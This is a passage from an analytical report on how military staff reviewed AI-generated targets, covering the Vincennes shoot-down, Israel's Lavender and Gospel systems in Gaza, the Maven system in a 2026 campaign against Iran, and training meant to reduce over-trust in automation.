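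The Gettysburg fired at the American jets a month after the study appeared. If the investigators were right that the crew relied too much on technology, Navy doctrine had not made that crew sceptical of it. One crew can't represent a whole service, but the study's comparison has the same weakness, since it sets the Vincennes in 1988 against Patriot batteries in 2003. The threats also differed, because Patriot crews were waiting for ballistic missiles, which left even less time for human judgement.

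Extra sailors help only if they check the data separately. Three others on the Vincennes supported the report that the airliner was descending, but Crowe noted that it was unclear whether they had reached that conclusion independently. If one man's repeated announcements convinced them, their agreement provided no additional check and made his mistake look better supported.

### Hindsight and the cases nobody counts

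Investigators of the Vincennes shoot-down could plot the airliner's altitude second by second and see an unbroken climb. The officer who advised Rogers had a readout that listed altitude as a number among other data, and the large display did not show altitude. One reading would have shown him that a report of the aircraft at 7,800 feet was wrong, but he would have needed two to see that it was climbing. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, wrote that a quick look would immediately have revealed the climb, a judgement that is easier to make with the full altitude plot and knowledge of the outcome.

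Investigators also judged the same evidence differently. Crist thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal, and he issued a letter of censure to the officer who had passed it on. Crowe thought it unlikely that this report alone had led to the decision to fire, since the aircraft was still heading for the ship and not answering warnings. The defence secretary withdrew the letter on Crowe's recommendation.

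Testimony can also hide contrary evidence. The crew first reported that the aircraft was at 7,800 feet and descending. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first told the public that it was diving and outside its air corridor. The inquiry found that it had not descended before the missiles hit or left the corridor at any point. One supervisor remembered 7,800 feet, which matched its altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when the wreckage was falling. Without the tapes, investigators might have concluded that the crew had correctly read a misleading display.

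Inquiries also begin after a disaster, so they can't show how often crews defer. If one crew rejects 99 of every 100 false hostile labels and another rejects only 50, an inquiry into a wrongful launch by either will find that the crew accepted a false label. To tell the two crews apart, investigators would need to know how many false labels each had rejected without incident.

The Vincennes inquiry reports that American ships in the region issued 150 radio challenges to aircraft in the month before the shoot-down, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. It also reports that at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one air-traffic control area in a single week that July. Many of those flights may never have come near an American ship, but the figures suggest that crews usually recognised airliners or at least left them alone. The inquiry does not record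 how often a display or a colleague had first suggested that an airliner was hostile.

A warship's crew can endanger airline passengers even when it is cautious and holds fire. In June 1988 the crew of the frigate USS Halyburton, without firing, repeatedly challenged a British Airways flight landing at Dubai. The airliner turned as instructed and nearly collided with another. The incident is on record because air-traffic controllers complained.

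The same gap makes it hard to say which conditions aboard the Gettysburg caused the mistake. The friend-or-foe identification problem existed across the fleet, and more than 30 American warships had taken part in sustained combat operations. Other crews presumably saw friendly aircraft return without a proper identification reply and did not fire. Investigators could compare those cases with 22 December to see whether the other crews knew about the fault, had more time, or trusted the display less.

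## Reports on how officers approved machine-generated targets in Gaza

The public evidence on how Israeli officers approved air strikes in Gaza after October 2023 comes mostly from anonymous sources who spoke to journalists, and the Israeli military disputes their account. Investigators of the Vincennes shoot-down, by contrast, could check the crew's testimony against the ship's tapes. The best-known claim from the anonymous sources is that an officer spent about 20 seconds on each name the Lavender system flagged.

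Abraham (2024) reported this claim in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with AI-generated targets.

### How Lavender produced names

The officers said Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said the software was trained to recognise the characteristics of known members and searched for them in everyone else. In December 2024, the Washington Post published a similar description from three people familiar with Lavender. They said a person's score could rise if he shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed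 his address or phone number, or appeared in Hamas files.

Anyone whose score passed a threshold became a potential target. Other software then linked people to their family homes and alerted an officer when they arrived.

The score threshold changed during the war. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said the army attacked people with lower scores on days when it ran out of targets. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, Lavender also began to produce the names of police officers and civil defence workers. Four of the six sources told Abraham that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people, which B. described as the figure at the system's peak. This is the reported number of potential targets, not the number of people whom officers approved or the air force attacked.

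The army first used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and judged the software 90 per cent accurate. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists wholesale. The sources said that from then on they were in effect supposed to treat the software's classification of a man as an order. They did not have to find out why it had chosen him or look at the raw intelligence.

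### What officers checked in 20 seconds

The 20-second figure comes from B. alone and describes his own work. He said he spent that long on each target at this stage, handled dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He only had to confirm that the target was male, and he said it doesn't take long to tell a man's voice from a woman's. The army assumed that a woman on the list was probably a mistake, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. If the target was a man, officers had permission to bomb him, subject to a separate check on the expected harm to civilians.

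According to Abraham, several sources said that confirming the target's sex was the only human check required before the army bombed the home of a suspected junior militant, so this claim has broader support than the 20-second figure.

This check could catch some bad nominations, but not the kinds the sources described as typical. Lavender sometimes flagged militants' relatives, people with the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned. B. said most of its mistakes happened because a target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man.

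Suppose a hypothetical list of 1,000 names wrongly includes 100 people, ten of them women. An officer who listens to a recording of each person only to check that the voice is male would remove the ten women. That leaves 90 mistakes among 990 names, so the error rate falls from 10 to about 9 per cent. His approval doesn't help separate the remaining mistakes from the correct names, because he approves every man. Listening to the same voice for ten minutes instead of 20 seconds would not change this.

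### What 10 per cent of 37,000 means

The staff drew their sample from people Lavender had selected, so the 10 per cent error rate is a share of the names on its list, not of all the civilians it screened. If that rate held across the whole list, 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were wrongly included. Sampling error alone makes this figure uncertain. A sample of 300, for example, would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

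The changing threshold could matter more. If the scores were at all informative, lowering the threshold should have raised the error rate. As an invented example, suppose the staff had sampled a list of 20,000 names, of which 10 per cent were wrong, and the army then lowered the threshold and added 17,000 people with weaker scores, of whom 25 per cent were wrong. The full list would contain 6,250 mistakes, or about 17 per cent.

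It is also unclear what the staff counted as an error. Abraham writes that the sample measured how accurately Lavender identified affiliation with Hamas, but he later describes the other 10 per cent as people outside its military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a police officer could count as affiliated without being a fighter. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the staff checking the sample used an equally loose definition, more than 10 per cent of the people on the list were not militants.

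Even an exact count of the mistaken names would not show how many people were wrongly killed. Before a strike, the army still had to locate the person and decide that the expected harm to civilians was acceptable, so many of the people Lavender marked may never have been attacked. One officer said that if a strike did not go ahead, his colleagues moved on to the next target, because another 36,000 were waiting. In some strikes on homes, the intended target was not there.

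The number of wrongful deaths could also be higher than 3,700, because that figure excludes people killed alongside a target. If the air force attacked 500 wrongly marked men at home and each strike killed the man and nine relatives, 5,000 people would die. A strike on a correctly identified militant can also be unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* reports that, according to the Israeli military's own data, 83 per cent of the Palestinians its forces had killed in Gaza by May 2025 were civilians. This figure can't be used to work out how many civilians died because officers wrongly approved them as targets, since it also includes bystanders and isn't limited to strikes on people Lavender had marked.

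### The military's reply

In a reply to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. Under IDF directives, analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions and the military's own restrictions. The IDF said that it assesses the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians separately for each target. In a later statement, the IDF (2024) objected that the media reports relied on unidentified sources.

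Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the commander of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit. The commander described software that finds dangerous people by their similarity to known militants, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no system tries to predict who is a militant. He said his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and he stressed that people made the final decisions.

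The claim about independent checks is harder to assess because the IDF described what its directives require, while the officers described what they did. Both accounts could be true if units ignored the directives or somebody relaxed them. *Expedient or Reckless* (Opinio Juris, 2024), which compares the two accounts, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

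### Later reporting and doubts

The Washington Post's investigation drew on documents and on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, many of them anonymous. It found more variation than Abraham's account suggests. Many analysts had to vet recommendations from Lavender and Gospel, another targeting program, and the vetting could take from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to validate a prediction from Lavender. Two people said the army reduced this to one when the war began.

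A soldier told the Post that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division had in some cases attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Another person said that at certain times soldiers only had to confirm that the target was male. This person considered halving the intelligence work acceptable in a war, but said soldiers had sometimes cut all of it. The IDF replied that its tools had, if anything, made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

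When the first reports about Gospel appeared, Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, wrote in a commentary that he thought it unlikely the Israeli military would give software so much autonomy, and that its lawyers had to sign off on every target. He was less sure by the time RUSI published his paper *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, about nine months into the war. He wrote that nobody could fully verify the claims without access to the systems, but that the reports about Lavender had challenged many assumptions. He now doubted that lawyers had rigorously examined every strike, given how many there were. If officers did spend less than a minute on each target, he thought the likely causes were automation bias, pressure to produce targets and fatigue.

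In a footnote to their 2026 study of West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues call the account that officers spent only seconds on each target "likely incorrect". They write that Israel's use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted, which they describe as rules of engagement. They cite only a 2024 report by Dwoskin, apparently the Washington Post's investigation.

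If so, their source only partly supports them. The Post's range of three minutes to five hours shows that the 20-second figure can't describe every review, but the Post also reports checks limited to the target's sex, and attacks with no corroboration. B.'s account and the Post's are compatible if B. was describing junior men whom Lavender had marked, after the army had dropped the fuller checks, and the Post's range mostly describes other targets, units or weeks. The explanation about confidence levels doesn't contradict B., because a commander who accepts a 10 per cent error rate may therefore tell officers to skip the review.

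### Why the approvals may have been so quick

If B.'s account of his work is accurate, he may have trusted Lavender too much or followed an order to accept its output. His superiors may have accepted so much harm to civilians that they saw no point in a closer check. Somebody else may also have reviewed the names before he saw them. More than one of these could be true.

B.'s account gives some support to the idea that individual officers over-trusted the system. He said officers made fuller checks at first, but came to rely on the system after finding that it was right most of the time. He trusted it more than he would trust a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and said the machine's coldness "made it easier". That remark also fits the idea of a moral buffer. But automation bias requires that contrary evidence was available to the officer, and B. doesn't describe ignoring any.

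Computer logs could supply that evidence if they recorded which files each officer opened and investigators matched those files to names that later proved wrong. Suppose a wrongly marked man's file noted that he had been given a militant's old phone. If officers had the time and authority to reject him but approved him anyway, over-trust would be a good explanation. But the army may not have learned which names were wrong. According to Sylvia, Abraham also reported that the army had stopped assessing damage after strikes on junior militants.

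The sources said they had to treat Lavender's output as an order, which suggests that officers accepted names because they were instructed to, rather than because they had come to trust the system. The written authorisation from the first weeks of the war would confirm this if it required officers to accept the names, as would messages showing how superiors responded when somebody rejected one. Records of review times would also help, because an order should shorten everyone's reviews at about the same time, whereas growing trust should shorten them gradually, and more for some officers than for others.

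Some officers had room to use their own judgement. One told Abraham he had added about 1,200 targets to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. But he may also have been responding to pressure, since B. said superiors shouted at officers to bring them more targets.

The order may have reflected over-trust in the machine by commanders, rather than by the officers who approved the names. The sample gave commanders some reason to believe that about 90 per cent of the names on the list they had tested were right, but much less reason to believe this of the longer list they got by lowering the threshold.

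Permissive limits on civilian harm could explain many deaths even if every target was correctly identified. Two sources told Abraham that the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. B. said the limit fell from 15 to five after the first week and later rose again. A former IDF legal adviser quoted by the Post said the accepted ratio in 2014 was one civilian for a high-level militant. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, warned in The National's *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024) against jumping to conclusions about the software and argued that any failures came from the rules people had set.

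A limit on bystander deaths doesn't explain why nobody checked who the target was, unless commanders also accepted some rate of mistaken identity. One source said the army did treat mistakes "statistically", and another said a junior militant was not worth an intelligence officer's time. A name that is 90 per cent likely to be right meets the earlier threshold only if a wrongful attack does at most nine times as much harm as a rightful one does good. If a rightful attack also kills a family, it does less good overall, so the threshold rises, and if those deaths outweigh the military gain, no level of accuracy can justify the attack.

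Investigators could confirm this explanation with the dated orders that set the limits on civilian deaths and the acceptable rate of mistaken identity, and with the estimate of civilian harm that officers had before each strike. They would also need to know how officers made those estimates. A soldier told the Post that, for about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, his unit used phones connected to a nearby cell tower to estimate what share of a district's residents were still there. If 25 per cent or less remained, the software showed a green light and the building could go to a commander for a decision. The method took no account of phones that were switched off or of children who had none. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

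Someone else may also have reviewed the targets for longer before the 20-second approvals. The IDF says that analysts examine each target independently, and IEMed (2025) says that Lavender helps create profiles that the military then analyses before any strike. A careful earlier review would make a quick final approval much less worrying. But *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems*, an article on the law of war, argues that the duty to verify a target applies at every stage, so the final approver would still have to check, even after an earlier review.

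The IDF could confirm that there was such a review only by producing the full history of a nomination, showing who examined it, when, and what intelligence they used besides Lavender's score. If the earlier analyst had read only that score, B. would have been the second person to rubber-stamp the same prediction. Abraham's sources said that junior men received no other human check. The Post's sources described a real review that soldiers sometimes skipped, so the histories might well differ between units and from month to month.

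### What anonymous testimony can establish

When several officers describe their own work in similar terms, their accounts are good evidence that a practice existed where they served. The accounts can't show how common it was across the army, or what share of the wrongly listed names officers approved. Fortune (2024) noted that Abraham's sources were unnamed and that it could not verify their accounts.

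In +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, a podcast from late 2025, Abraham said he wants at least three sources for a claim that rests only on testimony, and often uses four or five. By that standard, the 20-second figure is evidence about B. but not the whole army. Abraham also repeated that, for many months, the only check on a name was whether the target was male.

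He said that some of his sources feel guilty about what they did, while others are proud of it and see nothing wrong. A source who feels guilty might exaggerate how bad the system was. B. defended the statistical method, so he had less reason to invent a weakness in it. But he may have given a low figure because he saw speed as an achievement, and he was probably estimating from memory.

The Post's reporting makes the claim about male-only checks more credible, but both outlets kept their sources anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether the same person spoke to both. Israel's military censor reviews articles about security before publication, and +972 isn't allowed to reveal what the censor removed. Its sources may therefore have told it more than it published.

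### Why wary officers might still approve

The Israeli personnel in the experiment by Shereshevsky and his co-authors were warier of software than of human analysts. This makes it less likely that the officers in Gaza approved names simply because they trusted computers too much, and somewhat more likely that orders, pressure or permissive rules played a part. A participant who distrusted the system could refuse a strike, but an officer ordered to accept Lavender's output might approve a name despite the same doubts.

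Officers in Gaza also often faced a different choice. B. said that before the war Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives and did not know who they were. For many of these men, officers may have had no analyst's nomination to use instead of Lavender's. An officer whose superiors were demanding more targets could have considered Lavender worse than a good analyst and still used it.

To discount a machine's advice, people must also know that it came from a machine. According to the Post, intelligence reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human sources. A former official doubted that even the people preparing the reports always knew. The caution that participants showed towards the system would have been little help to a commander reading its output in such a report.

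## Target output goals and the time left for each decision

Pressure to produce more targets, of the kind that the Israeli officer B. described, limits how long staff can spend on each nomination. If *N* people do nothing but review, and they have to get through *T* targets an hour, the average time for each target is at most

*N* × 3,600 / *T* seconds

Ten reviewers with a goal of 100 targets an hour have six minutes for each target. Doubling the goal has the same effect as halving the number of reviewers. The six-minute figure assumes that one person does the whole review of each target. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander must each examine it, they share the six minutes and have an average of two minutes each.

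### What the average hides

If ten reviewers must handle 100 nominations an hour, they have an average of six minutes for each, which may be plenty or far too little depending on the cases. Suppose 90 of the nominations are tanks in open desert, which a reviewer can confirm in a minute. That leaves 51 minutes for each of the other ten. If all 100 are men whom software has picked out from phone records, and a proper check takes half an hour, the same reviewers can check only 20 an hour. They have to drop the other 80 nominations, let them wait or approve them unchecked.

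Reviewers can save time on easy cases only if they can tell which ones are easy. A school that a database still lists as a barracks may look like an easy case.

The average is also misleading when one officer has to approve every nomination. If 100 arrive each hour, she has 36 seconds for each, however many analysts work below her. Nominations also arrive unevenly. Suppose she needs an average of one minute for each, so she can handle at most 60 an hour. In a simple queueing model with random arrivals and review times, a nomination waits an average of five minutes if 50 arrive each hour, and 19 minutes if 57 do. If the targets may move while they wait, she has a strong reason to shorten her checks when she is busiest, even though the average time available over the whole day may look adequate.

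### Maven and the goal of 1,000 decisions an hour

The best-known output goal comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which helped develop the Maven Smart System for targeting. Maven gathers data from satellites and other sensors, marks possible targets in images and sends strike requests up the chain of command. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an American targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff.

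Army leaders then hoped that firing units could make "one thousand high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets. If all 20 people in the cell reviewed targets and each decided alone, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. If one commander had to make every decision, she would have 3.6 seconds for each.

Both figures are illustrations, because Probasco attributes the goal to "firing units" without saying how many people they would have. Other versions of the goal are easier to misread. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes the study as describing 1,000 "tactical decisions" an hour, which a commander would process with help from soldiers and the system. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* converts this into one decision every 3.6 seconds and suggests that the US military has already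 reached the goal.

Many of the 1,000 decisions an hour could be quick rejections, which would leave more time to check the possible attacks. If the 20 people could dismiss 900 nominations in 20 seconds each, they would have nine minutes for each of the remaining 100. Whether this would be safe depends on how hard those 100 were to check.

Probasco studied how the Army developed the software. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. In the corps's exercises, troops practised the whole process from finding a target to firing at it, sometimes with live rounds against practice targets. The study doesn't report review times or error rates, so it can't show that 20 people checked targets as well as 2,000 had. Both the rate of a thousand decisions an hour and the decisions' "high quality" were only goals.

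In their later study of West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues write that the corps used Maven to cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100, but the hundredfold reduction in Probasco's study is in staff, not time.

The study also contains some evidence that soldiers do not trust algorithms blindly. They were sceptical at first, and later switched the algorithms off when they noticed that accuracy had fallen. When changing weather made one algorithm perform worse, they worked with the developers to improve it. But these soldiers could see the mistakes and had engineers beside them, and an officer approving strikes in a war may have neither advantage.

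### Gospel's output

Gospel, one of the Israeli military's targeting programs, reportedly raised the number of targets from dozens a year to many a day. Shereshevsky illustrates such an increase by comparing a human-led process that identifies 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. A single reviewer who works 2,000 hours a year could spend 20 hours on each of the 100 targets. At 50 targets a day, the same reviewer would have less than ten minutes for each in an eight-hour shift. To keep spending 20 hours on each target, the army would need 125 reviewers.

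Output on this scale still doesn't explain the 20-second approvals that B. described for Lavender. Fifty names at 20 seconds each take less than 17 minutes. An officer who handled dozens of names a day had time to spend longer on each one, unless other duties filled the rest of his shift. The checks his superiors required probably mattered more than the number of names he had.

### The 2026 campaign against Iran

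The United States and Israel began a joint campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the US military used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before the system existed. US Central Command's published total was more than 1,700 targets after three days, according to Fox News' *US unleashes Operation Epic Fury, strikes 1,700 Iran targets in 72 hours*, and more than 7,800 by 18 March, according to Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM* (2026). Israel National News' *CENTCOM chief* reports that a week later Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, announced that US forces had struck more than 10,000 targets. The two sides reached a ceasefire on 7 April, but hostilities were continuing at the end of June, according to the Department of Defense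 Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026).

The totals average about 42 targets an hour on the first day and 17 an hour over the first 25 days. Twenty reviewers would have had almost 29 minutes per target at the first rate and 72 minutes at the second. The strike totals therefore don't show that anyone approved targets in seconds.

They don't show careful review either. Neither the number of reviewers nor the number of nominations they rejected is public, and the rejected nominations also took time to review. Planners had also prepared target lists before the war, so the first day's hourly strike rate doesn't measure how long anyone had to check the targets. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Maven helped staff do much of this preparation in minutes instead of hours.

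Maven could process more targets than the military struck. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. Twenty people working around the clock to review 5,000 targets a day would have less than six minutes for each. Manson thinks the military is gradually losing its ability to cross-check the results.

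Officials say that people still decide. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes a post by Cooper from March: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". That would be true even if an officer approved everything unread. Cooper also wrote in the post that AI tools can turn processes that took hours or days into seconds. Vision of Humanity treats this as apparent confirmation of the thousand-decision goal, but Cooper didn't say which processes he meant or how long the human decision took.

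CSIS claims that Maven can speed up targeting without making analysis less rigorous, because people can validate the labels that AI has put on images. But only error rates could show whether users check as well as before. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) notes that it is unclear exactly how the US military is using Maven in Iran.

American policy doesn't settle how much review is enough. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover decision-support systems. They want the directive to require careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. If a careful review took half an hour, 20 people could review 40 targets an hour at one stage, close to the average pace of the first day's strikes. If the same 20 people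 had to review each target at three stages, they could get through only about 13 targets an hour. Under such a rule, the number of qualified reviewers would limit the number of strikes.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound.

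The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* summarises Bloomberg's account, which draws on more than two dozen current and former US officials. The main targeting database still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guards facility. Satellite images showed the school walled off from the compound by about 2017, and images from the next year showed a football field and brightly painted buildings. An analyst recorded changes to the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main database.

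Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the officials also blamed haste and reliance on software. They said that the order for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened the time for finalising targets, and that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Zee News adds that nobody from the teams responsible for limiting civilian harm had reviewed the site. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

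If this account is right, the staff made an error of omission, because they took the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was current. Whether it was automation bias depends on what information they could get in the time they had. Someone working from the main database may not have been able to get the analyst's note. A recent satellite image was probably easier to find, and looking at one for two minutes might have helped in a way that ten more minutes with the old record wouldn't have.

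The strike's link to AI is still unresolved. The newspaper reports all repeat one investigation based on unnamed officials, so they don't corroborate one another. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that in mid-October 2026 the Pentagon still described its inquiry as ongoing and had not released the findings. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but that finding doesn't establish what part Maven played.

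Militaries also made such mistakes before they had this software. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. If staff had compiled the Iran list by hand in the same hurry, they might have copied the same outdated entry. To show that reliance on Maven contributed, investigators would need evidence that staff skipped a check they would otherwise have made, such as earlier target files showing that they routinely looked for new imagery.

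### Whether haste increases reliance

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that short decision times turn human supervision of weapons into rubber-stamping. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defensive systems. Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that speed can also distort oversight of targeting software. They base this on a legal analysis of reports about Gaza. Neither source tests its claim experimentally.

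The five-second minimum would do little to slow a targeting cell, even if Congress extended it to decision-support systems. One officer could still approve 720 targets an hour, and two could exceed the goal of 1,000.

People who are short of time may have good reason to rely more on a machine. Suppose software is right 90 per cent of the time, while an officer is right 60 per cent of the time after five seconds and 95 per cent after ten minutes. If their errors are independent and half of the possible targets are valid, the software is right in 86 per cent of their disagreements after five seconds, but only 32 per cent after ten minutes. The officer should believe the software in the first case and herself in the second. So greater reliance under time pressure wouldn't prove automation bias, because she may have correctly judged that she can learn very little in five seconds.

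The military experiments, including *Split-Second Decisions*, don't show that time pressure makes people defer more to wrong advice. But these experiments show little about the difference between 20 seconds and 20 minutes if their limits are as short as the 4 and 15 seconds that Salatino and colleagues used in a similar task, which leave no time to open a file or call an analyst.

A heavy workload may matter too, because a long queue of nominations creates the competition for attention that Parasuraman and Manzey link to complacency. But unlike participants with a fixed deadline for every decision, an officer with a queue can choose which cases to hurry.

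A better experiment would give officers a queue containing some bad nominations, each of which they could disprove in a few minutes. The researchers would vary the number of nominations per hour and show the software's recommendations to only half the officers. Both groups would probably approve more bad nominations as the hourly number rose. If haste specifically increases deference to software, bad approvals should increase faster among the officers who saw the recommendations.

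### Time saved on clerical work

Defenders of targeting software argue that it saves time on gathering information, which leaves people more time for judgement. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, founding director of Project Maven, as saying in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said staff used to move information by hand between eight or nine systems, work they now do in one.

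Software can also flag material that nobody would otherwise see. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that an analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images. When analysts have this much material, they may have to choose between quickly reviewing what an algorithm flags and not reviewing it.

By Cukor's figures, software that eliminated all the collecting would give the same staff 33 times as much time for analysis. Even if they handled ten times as many targets, they would have more than three times as long to analyse each one. This is a strong argument for the software if the army keeps the staff.

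The 18th Airborne Corps's result shows how the gain can disappear. If the 2,000 people in the Iraq cell had spent 3 per cent of their time on analysis, they would have done the work of 60 full-time analysts. At the same rate of output, twenty people doing only analysis could give each target a third as much attention. This calculation is only a guide, because Cukor was making a rough estimate and wasn't describing that cell. But with such a large reduction in staff, even a huge saving in clerical time may not leave more time for judgement.

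The military could test the defence with records of how long staff spent gathering and examining evidence for each nomination, before and after they adopted the software. It would also need the number of reviewers, the share of nominations they rejected, and the results of later checks on a random sample of targets. If the defence is right, the time spent examining each nomination should not fall, and reviewers should catch at least as many planted errors as before. Maven carries requests through the approval process digitally, so the military may already have much of the timing data.

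### More lawful targets and less restraint

Shereshevsky considers the speed of target production a deeper problem than automation bias, and his reason would hold even if officers reviewed every nomination perfectly. The laws of war don't require an army to attack everything it lawfully could. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they couldn't find and process enough targets. In an article with Yuval Shany, he argues that software removes the last of these restraints and pushes armies towards the limit of what the law allows.

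Suppose each lawful strike is expected to kill two civilians. An army that finds 100 targets a year would each month strike about eight and kill about 16 civilians. At 50 targets a day, it would strike 1,500 in a 30-day month and kill 3,000. The law weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage separately for each attack, so every strike could pass the test while monthly civilian deaths grew almost two hundredfold. Faster and more accurate review would help the army reach that total.

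Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical argument. He leaves open whether armies fighting a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software, or would attack as many targets as their staff could find. An army might also win sooner by striking more lawful targets early, which could save civilians later in the war.

The argument is strongest where a shortage of targets limits the attacks. B.'s account of days when the army ran out of targets suggests this was sometimes true in Gaza. In other campaigns, armies may run short of aircraft or munitions first. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the US military's process for planning air strikes needs 72 hours of lead time, and that faster targeting could leave artillery units without ammunition. They propose similar software to speed up air planning and resupply. If it worked, it would loosen two more limits on how much an army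 can attack.

Shereshevsky and Shany suggest, among other remedies, presuming that a strike is illegal if it relies on decision-support software and the harm to civilians exceeds a fixed threshold. They also suggest permitting such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that governments would have to define "high-value", and that stricter limits could encourage a defender to place more of its forces among civilians.

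## Tests of training against over-trust

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, says states should train personnel in what AI systems can and can't do, partly to reduce automation bias. There is little evidence that this teaching alone helps people catch a machine's mistakes. Experiments better support letting people experience the mistakes themselves, but the participants were students and researchers followed the effects for only a few hours.

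### What each kind of training is meant to change

Teaching people about automation bias, including errors of omission and commission, is meant to make them watch their own behaviour. This could help an officer who has lost the habit of checking, but it doesn't help her tell a bad nomination from a good one. In Skitka's experiment with pairs of students, this was the only training that reduced commission errors.

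Teaching people how a system works and fails is meant to correct their beliefs about its accuracy. An officer who knows that the software confuses men who have swapped phones knows which nominations to examine closely. But the teaching can backfire. Students in Dzindolet's research trusted an aid more once they knew why it might err, even when the trust was unwarranted.

In failure-exposure training, the aid makes mistakes while trainees are using it, and they find out afterwards. The aim is to change their checking habits by showing them what happens when they skip a check.

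Practising the task without the aid is meant to preserve the operator's own skill. An operator who can't recognise an aircraft can't tell when the aid has mislabelled it, however suspicious she is. Hawley warns that people who only supervise automation gradually lose this skill, as pilots who rely heavily on automated flight controls have done.

### Warnings and first-hand failures

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology compared warnings with exposure to failures in a series of experiments. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system on a spacecraft. When a part broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and displayed a diagnosis. The students could check the diagnosis by clicking on gauges and graphs, each visible for ten seconds. They also had two smaller tasks.

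In an experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, some students saw a diagnostic aid make false diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it might fail. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reports that the first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. But they did not monitor the system more closely when there was no alarm.

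Bahner and colleagues then tested training that included missed alarms, using results from 23 students. They told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for about half the students, and the experimenter made sure they found out. It worked perfectly for the rest.

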